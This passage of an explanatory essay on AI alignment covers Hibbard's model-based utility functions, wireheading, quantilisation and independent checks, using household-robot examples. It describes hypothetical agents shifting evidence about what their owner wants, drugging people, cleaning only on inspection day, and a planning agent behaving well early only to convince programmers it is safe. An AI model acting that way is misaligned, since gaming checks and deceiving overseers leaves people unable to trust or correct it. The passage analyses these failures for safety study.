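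Hibbard developed this idea in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His later agents learn a model of their environment, and their utility depends on what the model represents rather than on sensor readings. Such a robot would value the cup being on the table and treat a smile as a clue to whether its owner wanted the cup there.

The agent still has to learn what its owner wants, and it may be able to influence the evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading* distinguishes direct tampering from shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a clumsy robot doesn't know whether its owner would rather have a clean kitchen or be entertained. It can score at most 0.5 if she wants a clean kitchen, but 0.9 if she wants entertainment. It therefore has an incentive to tell jokes when guests are present and conclude from the extra smiles that she wants entertainment. A robot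 that allowed for the guests' effect would not be misled, but it would have to know how much guests make her smile.

An agent could also change what people want. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard calls this kind of problem corrupting the reward generator, and proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. A robot considering whether to drug its owner would have to judge the result by the values she had before the drug. By then, Hibbard was treating something close to Yudkowsky's second failure as a problem that designers have to solve.

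Judging the future by a person's present values has a drawback, because people also change for good reasons. A beginner who hates hard chess problems may come to love them, but a tutor who followed only her present tastes would never set any. The robot also still needs to know accurately what a person values now. Hibbard proposed learning human values statistically, which again raises the question of how much the robot can learn about those values from a person's face.

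Programmers can instead limit how hard the agent optimises. One method, quantilisation, has the agent choose at random from its higher-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a robot has 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one fools the camera. A robot that picks at random from the top 100 will choose that plan 1% of the time, instead of every time. This works well against rare tricks, but if 80 of the top 100 plans are jokes and comic falls, the robot will still usually choose one of them. It will also pass over the best honest plan 99% of the time.

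Independent checks can reveal problems that a person's expression doesn't. A second camera can show whether the cup is on the table, or the owner can inspect the kitchen once a week. If programmers add the results to the agent's reward, the agent gains by passing the inspection in any way it can, such as cleaning only on the day she looks. It has less opportunity to learn such tricks if they keep the results out of training and use them only to decide whether to switch it off.

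Even these checks may not work with an agent that can plan ahead. Another reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out that the programmers' own smiles are worth almost nothing to a machine that expects to produce smiles on a huge scale later. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to convince them that it was safe. None of the household robots described here could plan like this. The more immediate problem with them is that somebody has to carry out the checks, and an owner who keeps laughing at her robot may not think it needs checking.
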